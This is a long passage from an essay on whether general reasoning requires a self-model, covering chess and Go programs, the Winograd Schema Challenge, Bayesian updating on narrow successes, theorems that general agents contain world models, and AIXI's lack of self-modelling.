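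But this result averages over all the strings, and most of them have little or no pattern. Suppose only four strings could occur: all zeros, all ones, and the two that alternate. The program that predicts that patterns will continue would then be right every time and its rival always wrong. The real world seems to be more like this case. Objects persist, causes come before effects, and the same arithmetic works for money and for molecules. The theorem rules out a method that is best at everything, but a single method could still do well on most real-world problems.

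Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning requires assumptions about the problems one will meet. They also make the argument in terms of resources. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero, so a specialist will do better. This assumes that every task needs its own share, but someone who learns to count can use the skill in cooking, accounting and music without learning it again for each. They acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure and hurt when they compete, so experiments have to settle how much specialisation helps.

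Goldfeder and colleagues only partly support the bundle view. They describe human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities, and their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins should not also fold our laundry. But they reject any test of intelligence based on a checklist of skills, because the list would never end. They would instead measure how quickly a system acquires *new* skills. Suppose two systems have the same hundred skills, but one can learn another in an hour and the other never can. A checklist of current skills would score them the same, while Goldfeder and colleagues would rate them very differently. Someone who holds the bundle view can agree with them only by counting the ability to learn as one more competence, as Drexler does.

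Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend world models, because a system that can simulate what would happen can plan and attempt tasks it has never practised. A world model would give many competences a common foundation, which a bare bundle lacks. Goldfeder and colleagues do not ask for a self-model, and they mention "self simulation" only in a list of things an average educated person can do, alongside fine motor skills and spatial reasoning.

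### Breadth without a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise doubt that general intelligence is a single thing, but they keep the term. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general when the range of goals and environments is wider.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that anyone can turn a system's range of abilities into a single score without making arbitrary choices. Doing so would require dividing all of thinking into types of task, deciding how much each type matters, measuring performance on each and combining the results. A system that scored 3.56 under one set of weights might score very differently under another, equally plausible set. Generality is therefore a matter of degree in many dimensions at once. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people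 at others, sometimes within the same domain.

This matters to both sides of the dispute over self-models. If abilities do not fall on a single scale, excellence at one kind of task is no basis for inferring broad ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of IQ tests. Language models can score above the human average, but even if such scores go with wider abilities in people, they may not in language models. The same caution applies to Stockfish's chess rating.

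On the other hand, odd failures do not disprove breadth. Researchers can make an image classifier confidently mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Some critics conclude that the classifier never understood anything, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that optical illusions fool people just as badly, and nobody thinks this shows that people lack general intelligence. They also describe experiments suggesting that classifiers respond consistently to image features that people cannot see. So if somebody built a broadly capable system without a self-model, a defender of the open-world claim could not dismiss it just for making some bizarre mistakes, and would have to show that its range was too small.

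Chilson and Schwitzgebel are less committed than Minsky or Hanson, because their definition concerns what a system achieves, not how. Either a thousand separate modules or a single learner could meet it. The definition also doesn't require self-monitoring for errors, which they list with speed and modularity as ways the design of minds can vary.

### The argument by premises

None of these writers sets out to prove that general reasoning can do without a self-model. But their views suggest an argument for it:

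1. General ability consists of many narrower competences.
2. A system can have each of these competences without a self-model.
3. Combining the competences adds no new requirement.
4. Therefore general ability does not require a self-model.

If the premises are true, the open-world claim is false, even if nobody has yet built a general system without a self-model. Yudkowsky would reject the first premise, since he thinks the ability to learn produces the competences. Counting that ability as another competence in the bundle answers his objection but makes the second premise harder to defend.

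The evidence for the second premise comes from narrow systems such as chess engines, Go programs and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These examples are real but not a fair sample, because engineers had the most success with tasks they could separate from everything else. Defenders of the scope reply would exempt those tasks anyway. The premise is also about *each* competence, and some competences are partly about the solver. A research planner has to judge whether it can finish an analysis by Friday, or notice that it keeps making the same mistake. It could hardly do either without some information about itself. Leaving such competences out of the bundle makes it less clear that the rest add up to general ability.

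The third premise is the weakest because it risks the *fallacy of composition*, which is wrongly inferring that a whole has some property because each of its parts has it. For example, you can lift any brick in a house with one hand, but you can't lift the house. Such inferences are sometimes fine, since a machine whose parts are all steel is a steel machine. So the argument needs some reason to think that if each narrow competence can do without a self-model, the whole bundle can too.

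A bundle of narrow competences can be broader than any of its parts without needing a self-model. A phone might contain a chess engine, a translator and a route planner, none of which has any information about the phone or the other programs. This works because the owner knows what each program is for and opens the right one. If the owner had a problem that didn't fit any one program, something on the phone would have to break it into pieces and work out which program could handle each, and that might require information about what the phone's programs can and cannot do.

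Hanson's city is a better case for the third premise, because nobody assigns its problems from outside. Millions of specialists work together in New York without an overall plan of who does what, and the city copes with problems that no one listed in advance. But New York also contains a lot of partial information about itself, including maps, business directories, price lists and people's knowledge of whom to call about a burst pipe. The city suggests that a bundle can manage without a single complete model of itself, but it is a poor example of one that manages with no model of itself at all.

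A defender could instead count the combining as part of the bundle, as Drexler does when he counts the coordination of other services as a service. The third premise is then safe, because nothing outside the bundle remains to add a requirement. But the second premise now has to cover the *coordinator*, the part that decides which other part handles which problem, and the familiar examples offer little support for that. Stockfish's neural network and search procedure work together, but its developers decided in advance how, and they receive only chess positions as problems.

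## The view that narrow successes are partial evidence

Someone can accept that Stockfish does not refute the open-world claim and still think it should make believers less sure. Whether Stockfish should do so depends on why they believe the claim. Suppose a person thinks that all hard thinking requires monitoring one's own thinking, and concludes that open-ended reasoning, being hard, requires a self-model. A chess engine with no self-model refutes the premise. The conclusion could still be true, but this person has lost their reason for believing it.

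On this middle view, a narrow success is evidence about general reasoning only if claims about general reasoning led people to expect a different result in that domain. Few people write such expectations down beforehand, but the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter did.

### Hofstadter's speculation about chess

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that if programs came to beat everyone at chess, they would not be "exclusively chess players". They would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people, so one might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

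His reason was close to a claim about self-models. He thought real intelligence depends on an ability to "jump out of the system" and take an overview of it, roughly as well as people can. He argued that a program would need this ability to beat everyone at chess, and that nobody could then confine it to the game. He presented this as one of ten speculations and warned that they were personal opinions that might change.

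In February 1996, Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match against Kasparov, who recovered to win the match four to two. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* quotes Hofstadter's reaction: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that one can play chess without deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping. He therefore gave up his earlier view more than a year before Deep Blue won the rematch.

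He kept the idea behind it. He now ranked chess below music and writing, which he said require a soul. He thought it would be terrible if a computer produced either at an artistic level. In the same article, Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, wondered what the next "arbitrary measure" would be and suggested Go or filling in a tax form without being audited.

Herbert Simon and the philosopher John Searle drew different lessons from Deep Blue. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He said that Deep Blue really was thinking, because it recognised useless lines of play and discarded them, but admitted that he had not foreseen how much of its strength would come from brute force. Searle called chess a trivial game, since every position has an optimal move, and saw no more significance in Deep Blue than in a pocket calculator. Hofstadter had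 the most to revise, because he was the only one of the three who had said that no such program could exist.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's speculation about chess. Deep Blue could not discuss poetry or even answer simple questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. But Davis also thought Deep Blue's match with Kasparov proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" about something more important, the power of stepping outside a system, because Kasparov had found and exploited the program's weaknesses that way. Davis added that even if a later program left people no room to do this, a reasoner that can abstract would still be far more adaptable than one that can't.

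That may well be true, but if Davis takes Kasparov's win as support for the point, Kasparov's defeat in the 1997 rematch has to count against it, at least a little.

Hofstadter later considered correcting the passage for the book's anniversary edition. Times Higher Education's *Why being stranded is so inspiring* (2000), which calls the prediction "completely wrong", reports that he left it alone because he was no longer the person who had written it. In 2007 he said he would not have expected the world champion to lose to such a boring kind of program. He conceded that the loss and a car that had driven itself across the Nevada desert suggested there might be some truth in the idea that faster hardware would produce machines with something in common with our minds.

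At other times he was dismissive. In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he asks "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?", because we can't learn anything from the program about how people play. That is a fair complaint from someone who studies human thought. But his 1979 speculation was about what championship chess *requires*, and a program that plays nothing like a person is exactly the kind of evidence needed to test it.

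### Pronouns and stories

After chess, people proposed other tasks as signs of general intelligence. The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* summarises a 1998 article by Selmer Bringsjord, who taught logic and AI. He argued that computers would never be the intellectual equals of people, however often they won at chess, and proposed writing fiction as a better test. Language models now write competent stories, but they are broad systems, so their success doesn't show that a narrow program could write them.

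The best-documented case is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed in 2010 as a test of understanding. In each question, the test-taker must work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. The testers pick one of the two versions at random, so a rule such as choosing the nearest noun will be right only half the time. Doing better seemed to require common sense about whatever the sentence described, such as sizes and containers.

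*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how narrow systems failed at this task and broad ones later solved it. Six systems entered a competition in 2016. Most of them relied on knowledge that their developers had put in for the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. The best entry scored 58%. Three years later, a language model scored 90% on the main set of questions, while people usually score between 90% and 96% on sets of this kind. Its developers had trained it on a huge quantity of general text and then on similar questions. GPT-3 scored 88% without the extra training.

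In February 2011, Hofstadter warned Davis, who wrote most of the questions, that the challenge would attract clever engineers who would find tricks for one narrow kind of sentence without making progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues think he was right. Other researchers found that about one in seven of the questions could be solved from simple word associations, and that scores fell considerably once they corrected for flaws in the questions and the scoring. Models that chose the right noun often could not identify the right explanation for that choice.

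Hofstadter's warning has held up less well than this suggests. The models that did best on the challenge were not designed specifically to resolve pronouns, and their successors can do many other things. A high score may therefore have been a better sign of broad ability than the challenge's creators believed in 2022.

Kocijan and colleagues also conclude that they were wrong to assume a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to just because people use it. Much of the appeal of the open-world claim comes from the same kind of inference, since people do rely on knowledge of themselves when they plan research or run a business. Chess is the firmer counterexample to that inference, because a language model may have picked up some common sense from its training text, whereas Deep Blue certainly had no overview of what it was doing. These cases don't show that open-ended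 work can be done without self-knowledge, but they do show that people's reliance on it is a poor reason to think it is required.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used two neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to evaluate positions. The new version used a single network and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. It revived the argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson over whether intelligence comes from a few deep principles or from a mass of detail.

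Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for deep principles. The program did better by discarding all the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries. DeepMind had done this largely on its own, whereas Hanson expected AI to depend on components from many specialised companies. Yudkowsky was also impressed by the speed of progress. Within two years, programs that had never come close to beating a professional were so far ahead that the contest was no longer interesting, and this happened without any AI improving its own design.

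Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo. But he thought its success still favoured his view. If progress must be slow and piecemeal even for systems that have whatever makes people so general, he argued, then a system without that ingredient should not have advanced so quickly. An opponent could reply that the real world, unlike Go, is full of facts that take a long time to learn however fast one thinks. Yudkowsky asked anyone who relied on this reply to write it down as an assumption and look for evidence against it.

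Hanson answered that computer science had produced simple, general tools with superhuman abilities for decades. Computers sort lists better than any person, and linear regression, a standard statistical method, makes superhuman predictions with simple mathematics. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. In his experience, though, programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of these tools, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. He had never said that all the simple tools had been found, only that simple tools would not be enough, so he considered the discovery of one more weak evidence either way. He thought the best evidence about whether broad systems have to be complex would come from broad systems themselves. The human brain is arguably one, and until there were artificial ones, he suggested studying the broadest systems available, even if they were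 far from human level.

Some readers thought Hanson was giving AlphaGo Zero too little weight. One pointed out that it had replaced a combination of parts with a single one, which is more surprising on Hanson's view than the arrival of a new tool. Hanson said he was treating it as a change from N simple tools to N + 1. Another reader distinguished the trained network, which plays only Go, from the method that trained it, which could learn other games. This distinction helps Yudkowsky, because a method that produces champions in several games is better evidence about general principles than any one champion, although the games it suits all share the same convenient features.

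The two sides came closest to agreeing on what evidence would settle the question. A reader who leaned towards Hanson said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would move them towards Yudkowsky's view. Hanson called this a reasonable way to describe the relevant evidence.

In 2023 a reviewer scored the predictions made in the debate. The reviewer counted AlphaGo Zero as some support for Yudkowsky, but noted that DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information, had needed human games to get started. GPT-4 had learned from a large share of everything people have written, which suggested that accumulated human knowledge matters a lot, as Hanson had said. The reviewer thought neither man had clearly won on this point, and slightly favored Hanson overall. Several commenters disagreed, and one said that a prediction may not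 have been much of a prediction if people still can't agree on how it turned out.

Yudkowsky later cited GPT-3 as a simple design that generalised more widely than he had argued it would. The reviewer could not find a clear prediction of this in the debate. But GPT-3 is at least a broad system, which is what Hanson had asked for in 2017.

Hofstadter's opinions followed a similar course. Deep Blue changed his view of chess but left his view of minds mostly intact. According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, language models then made him doubt his view of minds too, because he had not expected deep thinking to come from a network in which signals travel only forwards. His book had traced the self to systems that loop back on themselves, so this surprise challenged his central idea much more directly than anything in computer chess had.

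### How far should confidence fall?

You can use probability theory to work out how much a narrow success should matter. Suppose you are 60% confident in the open-world claim. You then learn that somebody has built a *self-free champion*, a program that beats everyone at some difficult game and has no self-model. Your new confidence should depend on how likely this was if the claim is true and how likely it was if the claim is false.

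Say that people who believe the claim would have given such a program a 50% chance, because they suspected that a self-model helps with hard thinking of every kind. Doubters would have given it 90%. Now imagine 100 cases like this one. The claim is true in 60 of them, and a self-free champion appears in half of those, which makes 30. The claim is false in the other 40, and a champion appears in 36 of those. So champions appear in 66 cases altogether, and the claim is true in 30 of the 66:

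0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.66 ≈ 45%

Your confidence should fall from 60% to about 45%, which is a real drop but far from a refutation. If believers would also have given the program a 90% chance of becoming a champion, champions appear in 54 of the 60 cases where the claim is true and 36 of the 40 where it is false. The claim is then true in 54 of the 90 cases with a champion, so your confidence stays at 60%.

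You can use the same calculation to work out what to conclude if engineers try hard for years and fail to build a champion without a self. The table starts from 60% each time and uses 90% as the probability that doubters gave to success.

| Chance that believers gave a self-free champion | Confidence after success | Confidence after failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 93% |
| 50% | 45% | 88% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |

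The first row resembles Hofstadter's position in 1979. Anyone who was nearly certain that no pure chess program could beat everyone, because intelligence requires an overview of oneself, should have become much less confident in that requirement after 1997. The last row describes defenders of the scope reply, if they really did expect narrow programs to succeed. Their claim predicted nothing about narrow domains, so a program's success at chess doesn't weaken it. The years in which chess programs played badly didn't support it either, so these defenders can't cite those years as a sign that machines were missing something essential.

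People may be tempted to move to the last row after the event. Once Deep Blue had won, they could easily feel they had always expected it. The tests for a fair restriction apply here too. The AlphaGo Zero exchange has this problem, since Hanson and Yudkowsky had already seen the program when they argued, for the most part, about how surprising it should have been to somebody with Hanson's views.

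The same evidence can also be counted twice. Most people who think about self-models today have known about chess engines all their lives, so their confidence in the open-world claim may already reflect Stockfish's success. If so, they shouldn't lower it again each time someone mentions the engine.

### Ten victories in similar games

Programs have beaten the best human players at draughts, chess, Go and many other games. If one champion program without a self lowers your confidence in the claim from 60% to 45%, ten might seem enough to refute it. The odds start at 3 to 2 in favour, and if each success multiplies them by 50/90, ten successes reduce them to about 1 to 238, a confidence of less than half a percent.

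This calculation wrongly treats the victories as independent evidence. Believers gave the first victory only a 50% chance because they weren't sure whether self-models matter in closed games. Once it happened, they should have concluded that self-models probably don't matter there. Those who still believe the open-world claim might therefore give the next victory a 90% chance, as the doubters do. With those numbers, the other nine victories leave your confidence at 45%. In practice it should drop somewhat further, because the games are not identical, but it should end up much closer to 45% than to zero.

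The games are also far from a random sample of difficult tasks. Engineers chose them because they have fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and because a program can easily play millions of practice games. Success at ten such games should therefore not count as ten separate pieces of evidence about how programs would perform on tasks without these features.

Tests of language have faced the same pressure. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) links the weakness of Levesque's challenge to how easy it was to score. Researchers had suggested making systems explain their answers, but this would have made the questions harder to write and the results harder to judge. Kocijan and colleagues recall leaving explanations out of the challenge because they had no clear way to evaluate them. Tasks that nobody knows how to score rarely become famous contests, so few would appear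 on the list of machine victories even if machines did them well.

Success at an eleventh board game would therefore add very little evidence. A success outside the usual pattern would add more. The car that crossed the Nevada desert is an early example, since its designers could not list every rock and rut in advance. But the car had to track its own position and speed, which is already a modest self-model, so it does not show that a system can succeed without one. The most informative test would be a task that people who believe general reasoning requires a self-model had chosen in advance, confident that no system could do it without one.

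## Does a wide range of tasks force a solver to model its world?

Combining narrow competences can add a new requirement, contrary to what the bundle view assumes. In *General agents contain world models*, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a world model, and that an agent with only immediate goals need not contain one. Together, these results are the clearest proved case of something that becomes necessary only with breadth, though neither is about self-models.

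The team was addressing an old dispute in AI over whether intelligent behavior requires a world model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without learning an internal representation of its surroundings. Engineers have since built systems that handle many kinds of task without an explicit world model. Either these systems manage without learning how the world works, or they have learned it without anyone building it in.

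### The environment, the goals and the agent

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. At each step the agent sees the current state and takes an action, and the environment then moves to a new state with some probability *P*. For example, *P* might be the probability that a stiff door opens when a robot pushes it. *P* depends only on the current state and the action, and does not change over time. The agent has at least two actions and can reach any state from any other.

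A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, each of which is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also include alternative sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either carry out every step of a repair in order or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

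The agent may fall short of the best possible agent, but only by a fraction δ, called its *failure rate*. If δ is 0.1, its chance of success on each goal up to depth *n* must be at least 90% of the best achievable chance. On a goal that the best agent achieves half the time, it must succeed at least 45% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's design or training. It depends only on the agent's *policy*, the rule that determines its next action from its goal and what has happened so far.

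### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose the door opens on 70% of pushes. An observer wants to find this number but can't see the door or the robot's internal workings. The observer can only give the robot goals and watch what it does first.

The observer offers the robot a choice between a red button and a blue button. After pressing one, the robot must push the door 25 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than *k* times. The robot has unlimited time to return to the closed door between pushes, and it cannot change how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which button to press.

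The robot should press blue if *k* is 5, because the door will almost certainly open more than five times, and red if *k* is 24. The observer raises *k* one step at a time and notes when the robot switches to red. A perfect robot switches at 18, because the door has a 51% chance of opening more than 17 times but only a 34% chance of opening more than 18 times. Subtracting a half from 18 and dividing by 25 gives 0.70, which is the right answer.

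A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 might switch at 17 instead, where the two alternatives are almost equally likely. The observer would then estimate 0.66. Switching any earlier or later would put the robot too far below the best possible performance. The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome to recover the probabilities for the whole environment, which amount to a world model.

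Theorem 1 limits how wrong these estimates can be:

|estimate − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a door opens half the time, 2*P*(1 − *P*) is 0.5. With a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, the fraction is 0.5 / (50 × 0.9), or about 0.011, and its square root is about 0.11. The table gives the limit for other depths and for a much worse agent.

| Depth *n* | Pushes of the door | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
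|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Each push takes up two sub-goals and the button takes up one, so 25 pushes need a depth of 51. A depth of 2 is too small for even one push. The error limit of 0.75 at that depth is worthless, because no estimate between 0 and 1 can miss 0.5 by more than 0.5.

The agent in the last column may be only a tenth as successful as the best one, but its choices still reveal the probability to within 0.10 at a depth of 501. For any failure rate below 100%, the largest possible error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. An agent can therefore fail at long tasks most of the time and still have to contain an accurate model.

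Rare events are a partial exception. If the door opens on only one push in a hundred, the limit at a depth of 51 is about 0.02, twice the door's chance of opening. An agent could treat such a door as permanently stuck and still meet the theorem's standard.

### Agents with only immediate goals

Theorem 2 covers agents whose goals all concern the next step. If a robot has to open a door immediately and no other action is more likely to work than pushing, it only needs to push. It would make the same choice whether pushing worked 2% or 98% of the time.

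The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect, so any policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are. Even if the agent is perfect at its tasks, an observer who sees only its choices therefore cannot rule out any value between 0 and 1 for any single transition probability *P*. The choices may still show that one action is at least as good as another.

A competent immediate-goal agent without a world model is a counterexample to the claim that all competent agents need world models, but not to Theorem 1, which applies only to agents with deeper goals. Similarly, Stockfish is a counterexample to the strong claim but not to the open-world claim. Before 2025, someone could have cited many successful immediate-goal agents as evidence that general agents don't need world models, and the conclusion would still have been false. This shows that a claim about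 general agents can be true despite many narrow successes that seem to refute it, as defenders of the scope reply argue, but it doesn't prove the open-world claim.

The buttons also provide a counterexample to the bundle view's third premise, because the whole collection of competences requires a model that no single competence requires. For any single value of *k*, the robot needs only one fixed habit, such as pressing blue, which reveals very little about the door. But the right habits for every value of *k* together determine the probability to within a few percentage points.

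This case still gives the bundle view some support, because the robot doesn't need a separate part to hold the model. A table listing which button to press for each *k* would be enough, since anyone could work out the probability from it. Breadth does add a new requirement here, but the competences together meet it without anything extra.

### How much breadth is enough?

The DeepMind team tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced.

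All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error still fell at about the predicted rate as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This is good evidence that observers can recover a world model from an agent's behaviour, even when the agent fails at some goals. But each agent had learned an explicit world model and used it to plan, so the experiment is no evidence that capable agents must contain one, and that claim rests entirely on the proof.

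The proof requires the agent to be competent at only about *n* goals for each transition, rather than at every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) puts the total at roughly *n* times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 25 pushes in an environment like the one in the experiment, that is about 50,000 either-or choices, a tiny fraction of the possible goals. Nayebi also proves a version in which the agent only has to do well on average across this set, which fits the experiment better than the original theorem.

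In February 2026, Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* reduced the requirement further. The original goals, of the form "at most *k* openings or more than *k*", each cover more than 33 million different sequences of openings and failures over 25 pushes. Cifuentes showed that goals with only two possible sequences are enough, provided the failure rate is below one half.

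For example, the observer could ask the robot to bet either that the door will open several times in a row or that it will fail to open on a single try. If the door opens 70% of the time, three openings in a row have a 34% chance and a failure on a single try has a 30% chance, so a perfect robot bets on the openings. Four openings in a row have only a 24% chance, so it bets on the failure. The observer can infer from those two choices that the door opens between 68% and 72% of the time.

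All of these goals concern a single small environment, and the robot needs no competence in medicine, law or cookery. Whether an agent must contain a world model depends on the depth and variety of its goals, not on the number of subjects they cover. A chess program that could carry out any sequence of instructions over a series of games, such as trading queens in one game and losing on purpose in the next, could be general in roughly the theorem's sense and still be unable to do anything except play chess. Under the theorem, then, a system can need a world model even within a fixed family of tasks, well before it reaches open-ended reasoning.

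There may be no sharp boundary. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that an agent competent at goals about one particular transition must model that transition accurately, even if its model is wrong elsewhere. They also proved that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions using only its goal and the current state will exceed any fixed failure rate below 100% once its goals are deep enough. They concluded that real agents are competent at some goals and not at others, and that their world models are accurate in patches.

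They illustrated this with an agent in a maze of 625 positions. They compared the model implied by the agent's choices with the true probabilities to find which moves it modelled accurately. When they put a key and a door at places that passed this test, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at places that failed it, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

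Different kinds of breadth also force an agent to learn different things. In an earlier paper, Richens and Everitt had proved that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its *environment* must learn what causes what. An agent that only has to handle new *goals* can sometimes do without this causal knowledge. Suppose a lamp and a fan always come on together. As long as nobody changes the wiring, an agent can achieve goals involving both without learning whether one switches on the other. If an electrician disconnects the lamp, the agent needs that information to predict whether the fan will still run.

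### What the theorem assumes

Most workplaces do not meet the theorem's conditions. In a laboratory, chemicals degrade, so the transition probabilities change over time, and much of what matters cannot be observed. The theorem also assumes every state remains reachable, but a planner that ruins its only sample cannot return to its earlier state. The DeepMind team thinks learning a good enough model will probably be even harder in realistic environments, which is reasonable but goes beyond what they proved.

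The word "contain" in the paper's title also has a weak meaning, since the theorem shows only that the information can be recovered from the agent's behaviour. The theorem doesn't show that the agent consults a model when it plans, or that it stores the probabilities in any recognisable form. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* likewise allows for policies that capture only implicitly how an environment works. The table of red and blue buttons is an extreme case, because it contains the probability that the door will open but gives the robot no way to apply that number to a new problem.

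Cifuentes removed two of the original restrictions. The first was that the agent never acts at random. A robot can avoid learning by tossing a coin to choose between the buttons. It can then achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, but its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below one half. Under that condition, agents that act at random must also contain a world model, although its guaranteed accuracy is lower.

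The second restriction was that the agent sees the true state of the environment. Cifuentes showed that the result still holds without this restriction, even if every state looks the same to the agent. For example, if the robot is in complete darkness and moves at random for long enough, it will eventually push the door 25 times, so it can still do as well as possible by pressing the right button at the start.

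This extension relies on an unusual kind of goal, one that refers to the true states, so the robot can succeed without ever receiving a sign that it has. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, and everything looked the same to it, every policy would do equally well and we could learn nothing from its choices. Cifuentes also points out that penalising slow agents might make the result false, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

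Nayebi's results for partly hidden environments are closer to ordinary work, because the goals are bets about what the agent will observe. To do well at such bets, an agent has to remember some of its past. Suppose a robot has to bet on whether a closed door will open. The door looks the same locked or unlocked, but an hour ago the robot heard somebody lock or unlock it. If the robot doesn't remember which it heard, it will lose some of its bets.

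But simple bets require only a rough model. A robot that correctly bets on the door opening would make the same bet whether the probability was 60% or 90%. Recovering the exact probability requires comparing the door with lotteries of various known odds. Nayebi also stresses that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must draw a distinction that none of its tasks depends on. For example, a robot that never bets on the door doesn't need to remember whether anybody locked it.

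### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps a system in order, as a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature. Taken literally, the title would mean that even very narrow systems need models, which would make the argument from a wide range of tasks unnecessary and the agent with only immediate goals impossible.

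According to *General agents contain world models*, Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. Under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state with the same action. Conant and Ashby then interpreted this set of responses as a model of the system. But the regulator could use the same action for every state. For example, shutters that stay closed keep a room dark day and night, but nobody could learn from them when the sun rises.

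Nayebi attributes this loophole to the goals being short. A constant response can be good enough for immediate control, but it fails when a task requires several coordinated steps. The red and blue buttons close the loophole because neither is right for every value of *k*. A robot that always pressed blue would do well when *k* was 5 and almost always fail when *k* was 24.

### A model of the environment, not of the agent

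The probabilities that an observer recovers describe what would follow each action in each state, but not the agent that takes the actions. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of model. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions, a model of the agent predicts actions from observations, and a joint model predicts how the two will actually behave together. Information sufficient for one of these predictions may be insufficient for the others.

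Their example amounts to a hidden coin that the agent can either toss again or leave as it is. After either action, the agent receives an unreliable reading of which side is up. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because each further reading of an untouched coin can refine the estimate. Suppose, though, that a simple controller never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row. Three memory states are enough to predict the controller's actions, and a finite model is enough to predict everything that happens under its control.

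Theorem 1 guarantees only a model of the environment. That model must distinguish the agent's actions from other events, but it need not include the agent's abilities, faults or existence, unless these matter to the agent's goals because the agent is part of the environment.

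## Does being part of the world force a solver to model itself?

AIXI, a mathematical ideal that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is perhaps the most general reasoner anyone has defined, yet its model of the world does not include AIXI itself. The survey *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents the theory behind AIXI as a formal and objective account of what intelligence is.

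AIXI takes an action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats. At each step it considers every computer program that could have produced what it has received so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program that is ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much. AIXI then chooses the action that leads to the most reward on a weighted average across these programs. In principle it could learn chess, the stock market or laboratory chemistry, if a computer could simulate them.

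Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare agents like AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei watches the screen and presses buttons, and he doesn't have to think about himself because he isn't in the game. AIXI's hypotheses are likewise all about its environment. Each is a program that takes in actions and returns observations, and none of them is AIXI, since no computer can run AIXI.

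AIXI therefore shows that a solver can be broad without having most of what people mean by a self-model. It has the most basic grade of self-model, because it records its actions separately from its observations. Predicting what each action would lead to also gives it some information about what it can do. But its definition includes no information about where it is in the world or how it works.

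AIXI is a weak counterexample for real systems, though. Real machines have limited memory and time, so they may need information about their own limits that AIXI can do without. AIXI's generality is also less secure than it looks, because AIXI favors shorter programs, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) points out that the choice of language matters little when AIXI's method only predicts, but undermines the proofs that AIXI is optimal once it also acts. And AIXI is not part of the world it reasons about, so, like Stockfish, it doesn't meet the condition of the open-world claim.

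### The anvil problem

Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. A large enough computer could run it, and that computer would be a physical object that other objects could damage.

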